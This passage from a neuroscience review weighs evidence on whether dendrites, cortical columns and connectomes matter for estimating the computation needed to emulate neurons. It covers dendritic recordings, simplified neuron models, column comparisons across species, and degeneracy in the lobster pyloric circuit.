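Other researchers have recorded from dendrites in behaving animals, though not yet from human dendrites. Moore, Ravassard and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics of cortical dendritic membrane potential and spikes in freely behaving rats*, found far more activity in dendrites than in cell bodies. They implanted nine rats with tetrodes, bundles of four fine wires that normally pick up spikes from outside a cell. On 25 occasions, the signal changed overnight into something like a recording from inside a dendrite, with large, broad spikes. They think that glial cells, which form sheaths around implants, had sealed a length of dendrite against the wires.

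These dendrites produced 12.8 spikes per second while the rats moved about, compared with 1.99 in the cell bodies of pyramidal neurons, a ratio of about 6. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 5 for deep sleep and 10 for exploration, but the 10 is higher than the rates in its text support. If the ratio is even 5, most dendritic spikes never make the cell body fire. However, Moore and colleagues never recorded a dendrite together with its own cell body. They compared 25 dendrites with 657 other neurons, so part of the ratio could come from which cells the wires happened to trap. They also inferred from the shape of the spikes that they were recording distant dendrites. Their evidence that the wires had not injured the dendrites is stronger, since the spikes kept the same shape and rate for hours, and in one case for four days.

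Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, recorded the dendrites and cell body of the same neuron. They made cells in layers 2 and 3 of the mouse cortex produce a protein whose fluorescence follows voltage, and filmed several branches at once. In awake mice, brief events confined to one branch occurred 3.25 times per minute, more than 200 times less often than Moore's group reported. None of these events triggered a spike at the cell body. The method could detect local spikes, since the cameras picked them up when the researchers shone light on single branches.

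The two groups studied different cells in different conditions, which may explain much of the gap. Wong-Campos and colleagues could see only to about 230 micrometres below the surface, in mice that sat quietly. Moore's wires lay between 330 and 1,240 micrometres deep, in rats that were free to run.

Wong-Campos and colleagues describe the voltage as broadly correlated throughout the dendritic tree. For branches more than 300 micrometres apart, the correlation was 0.73 under anaesthesia and 0.50 in awake mice. Because of imaging noise, even identical signals would have had correlations of only about 0.94 and 0.85. Dividing by those ceilings gives 0.78 and 0.59, so distant branches in an awake mouse share much of their voltage, but not all of it. Waking weakened the correlation, and running might weaken it further.

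Most of the other evidence comes from calcium imaging, which records a fluorescent signal that rises when a cell or dendrite is strongly active. The review *The dendritic engram* reports that most such studies have found dendrites and cell bodies to be highly correlated during behaviour. Some of that agreement may come from the method. *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex* matched dendrites to cell bodies partly by requiring a correlation of at least 0.45 between their signals. That is a sensible way to avoid false matches, but it discards any dendrite that acts independently of its cell body, so pairs chosen this way are unsuitable for estimating how independent dendrites are. *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation* points out that calcium signals also miss small voltage changes, including the drops through which inhibition may control a branch.

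The case for independent branches is stronger in layer 5, where the tuft lies far from the cell body. In *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks*, Gable, Newman and colleagues (2026) imaged synapses and calcium together in the tufts of mice trained to lick in a chosen direction. Synaptic activity rose for hundreds of milliseconds around a tuft spike, mainly on the dendrite that spiked. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* reports that tufts and cell bodies in a motor area carry different information about movement, but the researchers imaged them on alternate days, so they could not compare the two moment by moment.

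An emulator of a layer 2 or 3 cell in a quiet animal can probably treat independent activity in dendritic branches as a small correction. It is unclear whether this also holds for layer 5 cells or for moving animals. Dendritic spikes that never reach the cell body may also matter for learning.

### One curve for a whole dendritic tree

Even if branches do act separately, the effect on the cell's output could be small. Nobody can yet measure that effect in a living animal, so Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) used a detailed model of a layer 2/3 pyramidal cell in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*. They adjusted the model's input until its dendrites behaved like dendrites recorded in living mice, then tested how well much simpler formulas predicted the model's voltage.

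The simplest formulas replace each input spike with a pulse that grows and fades, positive for excitatory synapses and negative for inhibitory ones, and add up the pulses. This explained about 90% of the variance in voltage at the cell body. Passing the sum through a single S-shaped curve helped slightly, and dividing the dendritic tree into 23 subunits, each with its own curve, raised the figure to only 91.5%. The simple formulas always explained at least 80% of the variance, even as the researchers varied how synchronised, fast and clustered the inputs were. The researchers also tested two other cell types. Simple addition explained 95% of the variance for a granule cell from the cerebellum. For a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, one curve explained more than 90% and five subunits explained 95%.

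This seems to conflict with decades of laboratory work in which dendrites were plainly non-linear, but Ujfalussy and colleagues show how both can be true. In a typical laboratory test, an experimenter activates a few neighbouring synapses one millisecond apart and compares the response with the sum of the separate effects. By this test, a model with a high ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors was strongly non-linear and one with a lower ratio was roughly linear. But when both models received input from more than 600 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses with fluctuating rates, as in a living brain, their voltages were almost the same apart from a constant offset. The test can also miss differences between models. Two models that differed only in how their NMDA receptors become less responsive with use gave the same laboratory result, but their responses were only weakly correlated under realistic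 input, where the same synapse often fires again before its receptors have recovered.

The NMDA receptors still had an effect in the realistic condition. When the researchers removed all the voltage-sensitive channels, including these receptors, a simple formula still fitted, but the best-fitting excitatory pulses became smaller and shorter. The channels therefore changed the numbers in the formula but barely changed its form.

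The researchers fed each input into two parallel channels, with time constants of about 6 and 26 milliseconds, and gave each channel its own curve. This improved the prediction more than increasing the number of subunits from 1 to 23, so timing mattered more than branching. The result is consistent with the ELM neuron's need for many memory units.

The 90% figure, however, describes voltage with the spikes removed. Extra subunits mostly helped to predict large rises in voltage, which is when a real cell fires, so a formula can explain most of the variance and still misplace many spikes. The result therefore does not contradict Beniaguev and colleagues, who scored their networks on spikes to the millisecond. The realistic inputs are also partly guesswork. The researchers chose them because they reproduced three statistics of the recorded dendrites, and other inputs might do so too.

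### Predicting neurons from their neighbours

*Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) applies a simple formula to recordings of real neurons. The recordings are divided into time windows, and in each window a neuron is either active (1) or silent (0). Fully describing how a target neuron depends on 20 others would require a probability for each of the roughly one million combinations of their activity. Lynn uses only how often the target is active and how often it is active together with each of the others.

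Many formulas would match those figures. Lynn chooses the one with the maximum entropy, meaning the one that leaves the output as unpredictable as possible in every other respect, so that it assumes nothing about how inputs interact. The result is a logistic model:

P(target active) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)).

Each x is 1 if that input is active and 0 if not. The bias b and weights w take whatever values reproduce the measured figures. This model is an ordinary unit of an artificial neural network.

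The model's score is also based on entropy, measured in bits. A neuron that is active in 5% of windows has an entropy of 0.29 bits per window. If knowing the inputs lowers this to 0.029 bits, the model has explained 90% of the variability. A high score is informative because the model can score low. For example, suppose a target computes the XOR of two inputs that are each active half the time at random. The target is active half the time whether the first input is on or off, and the same is true for the second. Neither input alone helps predict the target, so all the weights are zero and the model explains 0% of the variability.

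Recordings rarely show which neurons are connected, so Lynn lets the data select the inputs. The procedure starts with none, adds the neuron that lowers the entropy most, and repeats. It stops when the model correctly predicts, within two standard deviations, how often the target is active together with each neuron not yet included. Further inputs would only fit noise. The medians were:

| Recording | Neurons | Window | Inputs needed | Variability explained |
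|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 0.03 s | 214 | over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex | 11,445 | 0.67 s | 108 | 91% |
| Roundworm *C. elegans*, nearly whole brain | 128 | 0.59 s | 5 | 62% |
| Salamander retina | 160 | 0.02 s | 100 | about 30% |

In the hippocampus, the first input alone explained 17% of the variability and 15 inputs explained half, while randomly chosen inputs explained almost nothing until the model included nearly all of them. The figures for the visual cortex come from mice looking at natural images, and were nearly the same when the mice looked at a blank grey screen. The models also predicted statistics that Lynn had not fitted. In the hippocampus, they correctly predicted 99.85% of the rates at which the target and two other neurons were active together. These events are rare and their rates have wide error bars, which makes the test easier to pass, but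 models with random inputs failed it far more often. To check for overfitting, Lynn fitted the models on 90% of each recording and tested them on the rest. They did well up to the stopping point and got worse beyond it in the mouse recordings.

Lynn concludes that simple artificial models describe most neurons. The remaining entropy limits how far the logistic model can be from the true relationship between the target and the chosen inputs, so when little entropy remains, that relationship must be close to a weighted sum with a threshold. But the relationship is between cells that are active in the same time window, and the chosen inputs need not be the cells that make the target fire.

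If two neurons receive the same pair of inputs and both compute XOR, Lynn's procedure would pick one as the first input to the other, predict the other perfectly with a single weight, and classify it as simple. Real recordings seem to contain many neurons that could stand in for the true inputs in this way. When Lynn removed inputs from the fitted models, neurons could lose nearly 90% of them before the information about their activity collapsed. Lynn takes this as a sign that the neural code is redundant, but redundancy also makes it easy for a neighbouring neuron to substitute for the real cause.

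Lynn acknowledges that the weights may reflect shared causes instead of synapses, but argues that they resemble synapses in four ways. Few inputs have weights, a few weights are very strong, positive and negative weights are about equally common, and the weight from one neuron to another differs from the weight back. This is some evidence for synapses, but the stopping rule itself keeps the number of inputs small, and fitting each neuron separately makes the weights in the two directions likely to differ. Lynn also proves that the method recovers the true weights in an Ising model, a standard network in which neurons influence each other only in pairs and equally in both directions. Connections in the brain don't fit this description, and most recordings miss many of the relevant cells.

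The time windows also make it hard to tell a neuron's inputs from its outputs. In 0.67 seconds a neuron can receive a signal, fire, and make its own targets fire, so a supposed input may be a cell that the neuron drives. Lynn reports that the hippocampal results stay the same when the data are thinned to one sample per second. But thinning drops windows without changing their length, so it does not show what would happen at the millisecond scale on which dendrites work. Lynn's simulations of neurons with delayed effects give more direct evidence about timing. Simultaneous activity captured 83% of the explainable variability when the influence of past inputs faded over about one time step, and 98% when it faded ten times faster.

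The retinal recording is the only one made with electrodes, which detect individual spikes, and it has the lowest score. Lynn suggests this is because retinal cells get most of their information from photoreceptors, which the electrodes did not record. This is reasonable, but it means the score depends on how much of the relevant activity was recorded. The scores of 30% for retinal cells and 91% for cortical cells are therefore poor evidence that cortical cells are simple or that retinal cells are more complicated. The worm is the most informative case because the recording covers nearly all the neurons that could provide input, and there the model explains 62%. That may be an underestimate, because Lynn's tests suggest that the worm models could take up to ten times as many inputs without overfitting.

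With 214 inputs and 30 windows per second, the logistic model needs about 13,000 FLOP/s, nearly a thousand times less than the smallest emulator of the rat cell. This is not an upper limit on the computation needed to emulate a neuron, because the model is given the neighbours' activity in the same window, which an emulator of a whole brain would have to compute. The recordings do show that at coarse time scales, whatever dendrites add to a weighted sum has only a small visible effect on the joint activity of mouse neurons.

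### Whole circuits with and without dendrites

Errors in single-neuron models might average out in a network, or they might feed back and grow. Researchers have tested this by building the same circuit with detailed neurons and with point neurons. In *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models*, Christian Rössert and colleagues (2016) started from a detailed model of a patch of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. They moved every synapse to the cell body, filtered its current to imitate the dendrite's slowing effect, and fitted a point neuron to each detailed one. The simplified circuit agreed well with the original on most tests but was slightly less prone to synchronised activity across the network. They fitted the point neurons around one chosen network state, so the agreement might not hold in very different states.

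Yazan Billeh and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic integration of structural and functional data into multi-scale models of mouse primary visual cortex*, built a model of about 230,000 neurons in two versions with identical wiring, one with detailed neurons and one with simple ones. The distributions of firing rates were similar in both. This is limited evidence that dendrites don't matter, because the researchers tuned the connection strengths to match recordings, which can compensate for missing detail. Their detailed neurons also had voltage-sensitive channels only at the cell body, so the comparison tested the effect of the dendritic tree's shape but not of dendritic spikes.

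A model can also match recorded spikes without matching the voltages. *Sub-threshold neuronal activity and the dynamical regime of cerebral cortex* compares network models with recordings from the frontal cortex of mice making decisions. Networks of single-compartment neurons reproduced the spiking statistics but not the variety of voltages below the firing threshold. This is because every neuron settles near the same average voltage when thousands of inputs arrive at one point. Adding an approximation of dendrites fixed this, and it also made the neurons more selective and the simulated decisions more accurate. These results suggest that point neurons are adequate for modeling the spread of firing rates but may not be for modeling how well the circuit performs a task.

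### Choosing the test before the model

Because the result depends heavily on the test, researchers should fix the inputs, time resolution and error measure before comparing models. Otherwise they can unintentionally pick the test that favours the model they already prefer.

The inputs should be recorded from the animal and behaviour being studied. If no such recordings exist, the next best option is to test the model on a range of inputs that all reproduce the recorded activity, and to score each one separately. The range should include both synchronised and scattered input, because the XOR response works with only one of them. If the inputs are recorded neurons, a useful control is to remove those whose activity most closely matches the target's and refit the model. A large fall in the score would suggest that the model had relied on near-copies of the target. A stronger test is to stimulate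 some of the inputs directly and check the model's prediction, because a model that relies on causes shared by the inputs and the target should then fail.

The time resolution of the test should match what the receiving cells or the behaviour can detect. If a dendritic effect shifts a spike by 5 milliseconds, a model without dendrites will put the spike in the wrong window every time when windows are 1 millisecond long, about 15% of the time when they are 33 milliseconds long, and less than 1% of the time when they are 667 milliseconds long. If nobody knows how precise the receiving cells are, researchers should test several resolutions and report where the simple model begins to fail.

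The error measure should count the errors that matter for the purpose. For spikes, this means scoring large voltage rises separately, because an average over all moments mostly reflects quiet ones. The score also needs a floor, set by a model that predicts only the cell's average rate, and a ceiling, measured by presenting the same input repeatedly. If the cell's responses to the repeated input explain 80% of the variance, a point neuron that explains 72% captures nine-tenths of the predictable variance, and a detailed model can add at most 8 percentage points.

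## Deciding whether a repeated structure has a function: cortical columns

If the cortex consisted of many copies of one small circuit, researchers could work out what one copy computes and how much arithmetic it needs, then multiply that amount by the number of copies. The best-known candidate for such a circuit is the cortical column, a vertical group of neurons that runs through the layers of the cortex and shares a response property. Neuroscientists have argued about columns since the 1950s. In 2005, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams compared animals that have columns with animals that lack them and concluded that the column may have no function. The same method works for any repeated structure.

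### Mountcastle, Hubel and Wiesel

*The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes how Vernon Mountcastle recorded from single neurons in the 1950s, in the part of a cat's cortex that responds to touch. When the electrode went in at right angles to the surface, cell after cell down through the layers responded to the same kind of stimulus, such as pressure on the skin or the turning of a joint, on the same patch of the body. When it went in at 45 degrees, the patch shifted gradually as the electrode advanced. From these shifts, Mountcastle inferred in 1957 that the cortex contains vertical columns up to half a millimetre wide.

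Neuroanatomists at the time thought of the cortex mainly as horizontal layers, and Mountcastle's co-workers asked not to be named as authors of the paper. Mountcastle and the anatomist Tom Powell later repeated the work in macaque monkeys and tried to match each recording to a place in the tissue. The preferred stimulus changed about every 500 micrometres, but the tissue had no visible borders at those points.

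David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel applied the method to the visual cortex, where many cells respond best to an edge at one particular angle. Cells along a vertical path tended to prefer the same angle. This fit their theory of vision, in which cells that detect an edge in one exact position feed a cell that detects the same edge anywhere nearby, because a column would put these connected cells side by side. Hubel and Wiesel had no direct evidence about the connections, so they relied on the column and the proposed wiring to make each other plausible. Haueis thinks this was a productive way to explore an unknown field, but it made the early case for the column as a processing unit partly circular.

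Hubel and Wiesel found clear evidence of another kind of column almost by accident. In work published in 1965, they cut a muscle of one eye in newborn kittens to make them squint. The kittens' sight seemed normal, but almost every cell in their visual cortex responded mainly to one eye, and cells that preferred the same eye sat together. Normal cats have a weaker version of the same grouping. Hubel and Wiesel (1968) later described the monkey's visual cortex as a set of independent mosaics laid over one another. Each neuron belongs to one column for its preferred angle and another for its preferred eye, and the borders of these columns cross, so there is no single way to divide the cortex into columns and count them.

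### Four structures called columns

Javier DeFelipe, Henry Markram and Kathleen Rockland, who edited *The Neocortical Column* (2012), complain that researchers use "column" for several distinct things. Four of these meanings come up repeatedly in the debate.

Minicolumns are vertical strings of cell bodies, less than 50 micrometres across, visible in stained tissue. Orientation columns are groups of cells that prefer the same angle. The two are similar in width but do not seem to match one to one. In one of Hubel and Wiesel's long recordings from a monkey, the preferred angle changed by 10 degrees every 25 to 30 micrometres, so a full cycle of 180 degrees would take about half a millimetre. Each step is roughly as wide as a minicolumn, but when Hubel and Wiesel examined the tissue, they counted 32 strings of cells along a path with only 22 changes of angle. The shapes also differ, because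 cells with the same preferred angle often form long, curving slabs when seen from above, rather than pillars.

Ocular dominance columns are stripes in which most cells prefer the same eye. In monkeys they are 250 to 500 micrometres wide and clearest in layer 4, where fibres carrying signals from the two eyes end in separate bands. Barrels are clusters of cells in layer 4 of the touch cortex of mice, rats and some other animals. *Excitatory neuronal connectivity in the barrel cortex* credits Woolsey and Van der Loos with showing that the barrels form a map of the whiskers on the snout. Their visible edges make barrels the most convincing columns under a microscope. However, according to the review *Development of ocular dominance columns across rodents and other species*, it is more accurate to call barrels a map of the whiskers. Whiskers are separate objects, so a map of them has gaps whether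 or not each barrel is a processing unit.

### Comparing animals with and without columns

Horton and Adams's method is to name an ability that the structure is supposed to support, then find related species, or individuals of one species, that differ in whether they have the structure. If the animals without it perform just as well, the structure is not necessary for that ability.

Haueis and Margulies (2026) report in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* that rats and squirrels have no orientation columns, yet many of their cells are highly selective for angle. They also report that raccoons, beavers and cats have whiskers but no barrels, while guinea pigs have barrels but do not sweep their whiskers back and forth to explore as rats do, and that some primates have ocular dominance columns and others lack them, although their vision is similar.

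Comparisons between species are suggestive at best. A squirrel differs from a cat in many ways besides its orientation columns, and it may produce the same behaviour with different structures, which biologists call degeneracy. The guinea pig shows only that barrels do not exist solely for whisking, since they could still help with touch. Whether two species seem to have similar vision also depends on which aspects of vision researchers measured.

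Comparing individuals of one species works better because they are alike in so many other ways. Squirrel monkeys are the best-known case. Haueis and Margulies report that 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined had no ocular dominance columns, and that others had them in only part of the visual cortex, although their sight was intact. The traditional guess is that these columns help the brain perceive depth by comparing the two eyes' images. If so, monkeys without the columns should perceive depth less well.

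The evidence that depth perception does not require ocular dominance columns is weak. Li, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes*, trace it to one experiment by Margaret Livingstone's group, who showed a squirrel monkey patterns of random dots that reveal depth only to a viewer who combines both eyes' images. The electrical responses of the monkey's visual cortex matched the depth cues. But the group tested only that monkey and did not examine its brain for columns, so it may have had them. A proper test would measure depth perception and columns in the same monkeys.

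Li, Yao and colleagues looked for columns with a more sensitive method. They removed one eye from three squirrel monkeys and injected a nerve-blocking toxin into one eye of each of two others. They then stained the visual cortex for the products of genes that switch on soon after a neuron fires. Ocular dominance columns would have appeared in layer 4 as alternating stripes of active and quiet cells, but layer 4 looked uniform in all five animals.

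The two injected animals are weak evidence, because the toxin had no detectable effect on the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. Without a difference between the eyes, even a monkey with columns might look uniform. That leaves three animals. If 30% of squirrel monkeys lack columns, three unrelated animals would all lack them only about 3% of the time (0.3³ = 0.027). Li, Yao and colleagues suspect that their monkeys were related. Alternatively, columns may be rarer than the 30% figure implies, and several older studies also found none.

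### When a missing structure turns out to exist

The method also fails if the structure is present but researchers have missed it. Most neuroscientists believed that the mouse visual cortex had no ocular dominance columns, and some theoretical models explained why it could not have them. In *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025) reported a similar structure there. They imaged layer 4 in nine mice, with an average of about 5,800 responsive neurons per mouse, while showing moving stripes to one eye at a time. They scored each neuron from −1 (responded only to the eye on the same side of the head) to +1 (responded only to the opposite eye).

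The average score was 0.31, so the opposite eye dominated. But the researchers found clusters about 160 micrometres across where the average fell to −0.07. Randomly rearranging the data did not produce clusters as strong. The clusters also weakened when the researchers swapped the scores of neurons a short distance apart, so they were not a side effect of the border between the region that receives input from both eyes and the region that receives input from one. The clusters extended up into layers 2 and 3 and down into the top of layer 5.

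Goltstein and colleagues think it is too early to say whether these clusters are the same kind of structure as a monkey's columns. The clusters are smaller and do not form stripes. Since a score near zero means a roughly equal response to both eyes, they could be regions that combine the eyes' signals. They also have no detectable relationship to the map of the visual field, unlike the columns of cats and monkeys.

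Whether the marmoset, a small monkey, appears to have ocular dominance columns depends on the method used to look for them. Li, Yao and colleagues count it among the species with clear columns, because staining for active genes revealed them in adults. The review *A simpler primate brain* reports that neither electrodes nor optical imaging has produced strong evidence of them in any individual marmoset. An investigator comparing species with and without columns could therefore put the marmoset in either group.

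### How a regular structure can arise without a function

A pattern can be a by-product of how the brain develops. In cats and monkeys, fibres carrying signals from the two eyes start out mixed in layer 4 and gradually separate. Most researchers think that neural activity drives the sorting. Neighbouring cells in one eye tend to be active together, so if connections that are active together strengthen one another, fibres from the same eye gather in patches. The resulting stripes may not be useful even if the learning rule that produces them is very useful. Li, Yao and colleagues describe a theoretical study in which one developmental process produces stripes, blobs or a uniform layer, depending on how correlated the activity is and how unequal the two eyes are. Consistent with this, a squirrel monkey with a squint had large, clear columns, as did Hubel and Wiesel's kittens.

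Columns could also save wiring. Suppose each cell connects to a fixed number of the nearest cells that share its preference. If k kinds of cell are evenly mixed across the cortex, those partners are spread over an area k times as large as they would be if each kind were grouped together, so the average connection is √k times as long. With two kinds, one for each eye, it is 41% longer, and with twelve preferred angles it is about 3.5 times as long. The real saving would be smaller, because cells also connect to cells with other preferences, and those near the edge of a patch have fewer similar neighbours. Shorter wires save space and energy, so evolution could favour columns even if they contribute nothing to what the circuit computes.

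Which of these explanations is right affects how much compute an emulation needs, but perhaps less than one would expect. A connection in a simulation takes the same arithmetic whatever its length. If columns only save wire, a programmer can store the neurons in any order and get the same output, provided the signal delays stay the same. But the simulation still needs all the neurons and connections, because showing that their arrangement has no function does not show that they can be left out.

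Neutral evolution, the spread by chance of changes that neither help nor harm, can make a structure indispensable without it ever having been useful. For example, one group of cells might do a job alone until a chance mutation adds a second group that can do some of the same work. Mutations that weaken the first group are then harmless, because the second compensates, so they can spread by chance. Eventually neither group can do the job alone. The animal now needs two groups for a job its ancestors did with one, although no step improved anything. Biologists call this constructive neutral evolution, and they know it mainly from molecular machines built of several proteins. Applying it to cortical columns is speculative, but it is a reason to be careful when interpreting experiments that damage a structure, because the damage could impair the animal even if the structure never gave it an advantage.

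The explanations predict different results when researchers compare animals or remove the structure:

| Explanation | Animals that never had the structure | Animals that lose it | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps the circuit compute | Worse at a particular task, unless something else compensates | Worse at that task | Performance improves as the structure becomes more distinct |
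| It saves wiring | Equally able, but with longer connections or more tissue | Little change if the connections survive | The structure is strongest where similar cells are most heavily connected |
| It is a by-product of development | Equally able, with no extra wiring | Little change if the connections survive | Its form changes with early experience |
| It evolved neutrally and the animal came to depend on it | Equally able | Worse | Ancestors without it had the same ability |

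Goltstein and colleagues point out that an experimenter could hardly eliminate the columnar arrangement without disrupting the circuits that form it. Natural variation may provide more promising evidence. The clusters are more distinct in some of the mice they studied than in others, and mice use differences between the two eyes' images to judge distance, so researchers could check whether mice with clearer clusters judge distance better. If they do not, this would count against a role in depth perception, though a small study could easily miss a modest effect.

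### The case for a common unit

Mountcastle continued to defend the column for decades. In 1978, he proposed that the minicolumn was the basic unit of the cortex because its cells are connected more strongly up and down than sideways. On this view, areas differ in what they do largely because they receive different inputs and send their outputs to different places. The squirrel monkeys are only part of the comparative evidence. The review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports modular patterns in the auditory cortex of cats and echidnas, in the touch cortex of the platypus, and in motor areas and the association areas that combine information. A pattern shared by such distantly related mammals may well be useful, but they might share only a developmental process that tends to produce patches.

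Jeff Hawkins has proposed the most ambitious account of what a column might do. In his theory, as summarised in *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025), the cortex contains thousands of small "brains", each a column that can learn models of complete objects. When you touch a coffee cup with one finger, a column that receives signals from that fingertip would combine what the finger feels with a signal for where the finger is on the cup. As the finger moves, the column would learn which features lie where. Other columns would do the same for other fingers or for patches of the retina, and connections between columns would let them agree on what the object is. A more recent version, *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025), extends the theory to long-range connections between areas.

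The theory would explain why so much of the cortex looks alike, since every part would do the same thing with different inputs. It also makes the risky prediction that even the areas closest to the senses should represent whole objects and positions on them. But the theory is a proposal about what a column could compute, and the similarity across the cortex does not confirm it, because other theories explain that similarity too.

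*Feedforward extraction of behaviorally significant information by neocortical columns* offers a rival explanation in which the column has a simpler function. Its working unit is a group of seven minicolumns, about 150 micrometres across, that extracts one kind of feature from its input. Seven of these groups make a macrocolumn about 450 micrometres across. Each group contains 200 to 400 excitatory cells in layer 4, which the modellers argue is enough to extract the feature. The model shows that a group of this size could work as a unit, but a model cannot show that the cortex divides its cells this way.

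The canonical microcircuit is a proposed common design for cortical circuits that, unlike the column, has no defined borders. Rodney Douglas and colleagues proposed it in 1991, based on the visual cortex of the cat. Haueis and Margulies describe the version that Nuno da Costa and Kevan Martin favour, in which cells in layer 4 receive weak input from the thalamus and pass signals to layers 2 and 3. These layers exchange signals with layer 5, which also sends signals to layer 6 and to structures below the cortex. Inhibitory cells take part throughout. The model specifies which types of cell connect to which, but not how wide the circuit is or where one copy ends.

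Some researchers also assign a computation to this circuit. According to *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* (2026), Andre Bastos and colleagues gave each group of layers a role in predictive coding, a theory in which higher areas predict the activity of lower ones and the lower areas send back the errors. The layered wiring would keep the predictions separate from the incoming evidence. The circuit's connections are compatible with this role but do not establish it. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) cautions that a recurring circuit does not mean that every region does the same computation with interchangeable parts. It cites evidence that the circuit's excitatory and inhibitory components vary between cortical systems.

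In 2015, Henry Markram and colleagues in the Blue Brain Project published the most detailed attempt to build a column, a reconstruction of a small volume of rat touch cortex. Rössert's group later simplified this model to point neurons. Haueis notes that Markram's group called the volume a "microcircuit", presumably because the hind-limb area they modelled has no anatomical columns. The researchers therefore had to choose where the volume ended. Their work shows that a piece of cortex this size is practical to simulate, but not that the brain uses such pieces as units.

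### What to keep of the column

Haueis and Margulies argue that the concept of the cortical column has failed at its main purpose, which was to identify a building block that is anatomically distinct and does the same computation everywhere in the cortex. They give three reasons. First, researchers have found no general borders between columns. In data from the cat's visual cortex that Haueis and Margulies reproduce, 90% of synapses connect with neurons more than 100 micrometres from the minicolumn. Second, many areas are not organised in columns. In the primary auditory cortex, for example, maps of response properties are often confined to particular layers. Third, columns vary between species and between individuals. They stress that these problems have persisted despite seven decades of better methods, so more data of the same kind is unlikely to solve them.

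Their argument is strong against columns as discrete blocks with clear borders, but weaker against a looser kind of unit. A group of cells can work together without a visible border, and *Short excitatory projections promote burst activity and modular functional organization* suggests that column-like behaviour can emerge simply because neurons connect mostly to near neighbours. The mouse findings also make the differences between species look less sharp than they did in 2005. They still don't support the idea of one standard unit, because the mouse clusters differ from a monkey's stripes in size and shape.

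There are three positions on what to do next. Horton and Adams would give up the search for a common building block and describe the circuits of each area separately. Da Costa and Martin would continue the search with the canonical microcircuit, which they see as a continuous network whose parts the cortex recruits as needed. This avoids the problem of borders and allows for cells with mixed responses, but Haueis and Margulies consider it an open question whether the same circuit exists in all mammals. Haueis would stop treating the column as a building block but keep the word for particular structures. Ocular dominance columns, for example, are useful for checking the resolution of a new brain scanner and for studying development.

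Even if a repeated structure has a function, it may not perform the same computation everywhere. Circuits with the same wiring diagram can map inputs to outputs differently if their connections have different strengths. For example, training could make the same layer of artificial units detect edges in photographs or errors in grammar by changing only the strengths of its connections.

Similar structure is better evidence of similar computational cost than of similar computation. The artificial layer uses the same number of FLOPs for either job. Similarly, if two patches of cortex have the same cell types in similar numbers, with similar connections and firing rates, an emulator large enough for one is probably about the right size for the other once researchers refit its parameters. This is only a guess until they fit the same design to recordings from both patches and get the same accuracy.

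## Inferring function from a wiring diagram

A connectome lists every neuron in a nervous system and every synapse between them. To make one, researchers usually cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph these with an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice. They now have nearly complete connectomes for a few small animals. The first, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, is nearly 40 years old. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, review the recent ones for the fruit fly, which has fewer than 200,000 neurons, and call such maps necessary but not sufficient for understanding a brain. Even a perfect map leaves some questions open, because the strengths of connections matter as well as the wiring.

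A connectome shows which cells connect, in which direction, and through how many synapses. It does not show how strongly each synapse acts, or the signals that diffuse between cells outside synapses. Researchers have to infer whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell from the neurotransmitter it probably releases.

A circuit of two neurons that inhibit each other shows how much this can matter. Let w be the strength of the inhibition, including how readily the receiving cell responds. In a simple model, while both cells are active,

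τ dD/dt = −(1 − w)D + I,

where D is the difference between the cells' activity, I is the difference between their outside inputs, and τ is the time constant of the cells. If w is 0.5, D settles at twice I, so the circuit amplifies contrast. If w is exactly 1, D adds up I over time and keeps the total after the input stops, so the circuit is a memory. If w is above 1, any small difference grows until one cell silences the other, so the circuit picks a winner. A connectome could look the same in all three cases.

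### Many settings, one rhythm

Different circuits can also perform the same function. This degeneracy complicates comparisons between animals with and without cortical columns. The best-studied example of degeneracy is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups fire bursts in a fixed order about every 1.5 seconds.

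Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit. Each version had three model neurons linked by seven inhibitory synapses. One neuron represented the pacemaker cells, and the other two represented the groups that follow them, LP and PY. Four synapses could take any of five strengths and three any of six, from zero to a level that nearly fixes the receiving cell's voltage. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Combining all these options gives 5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000 circuits.

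About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers measured 15 features, such as burst length and the gaps between bursts, in recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 features fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. These circuits included all 150 combinations of model neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero (no synapse). The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in the animal. Circuits with identical synapses but different neurons could produce silent cells, irregular bursts or bursts in the wrong order.

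The 2.2% is a share of the settings that the researchers chose to simulate, so it does not show how much real lobsters vary. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to critically examine the conclusion that real circuits vary so widely. Marder reported in an abstract for the 27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting (2018) that many important properties of the real circuit vary two- to sixfold between animals, which is substantial but much less than the hundredfold range of the simulations.

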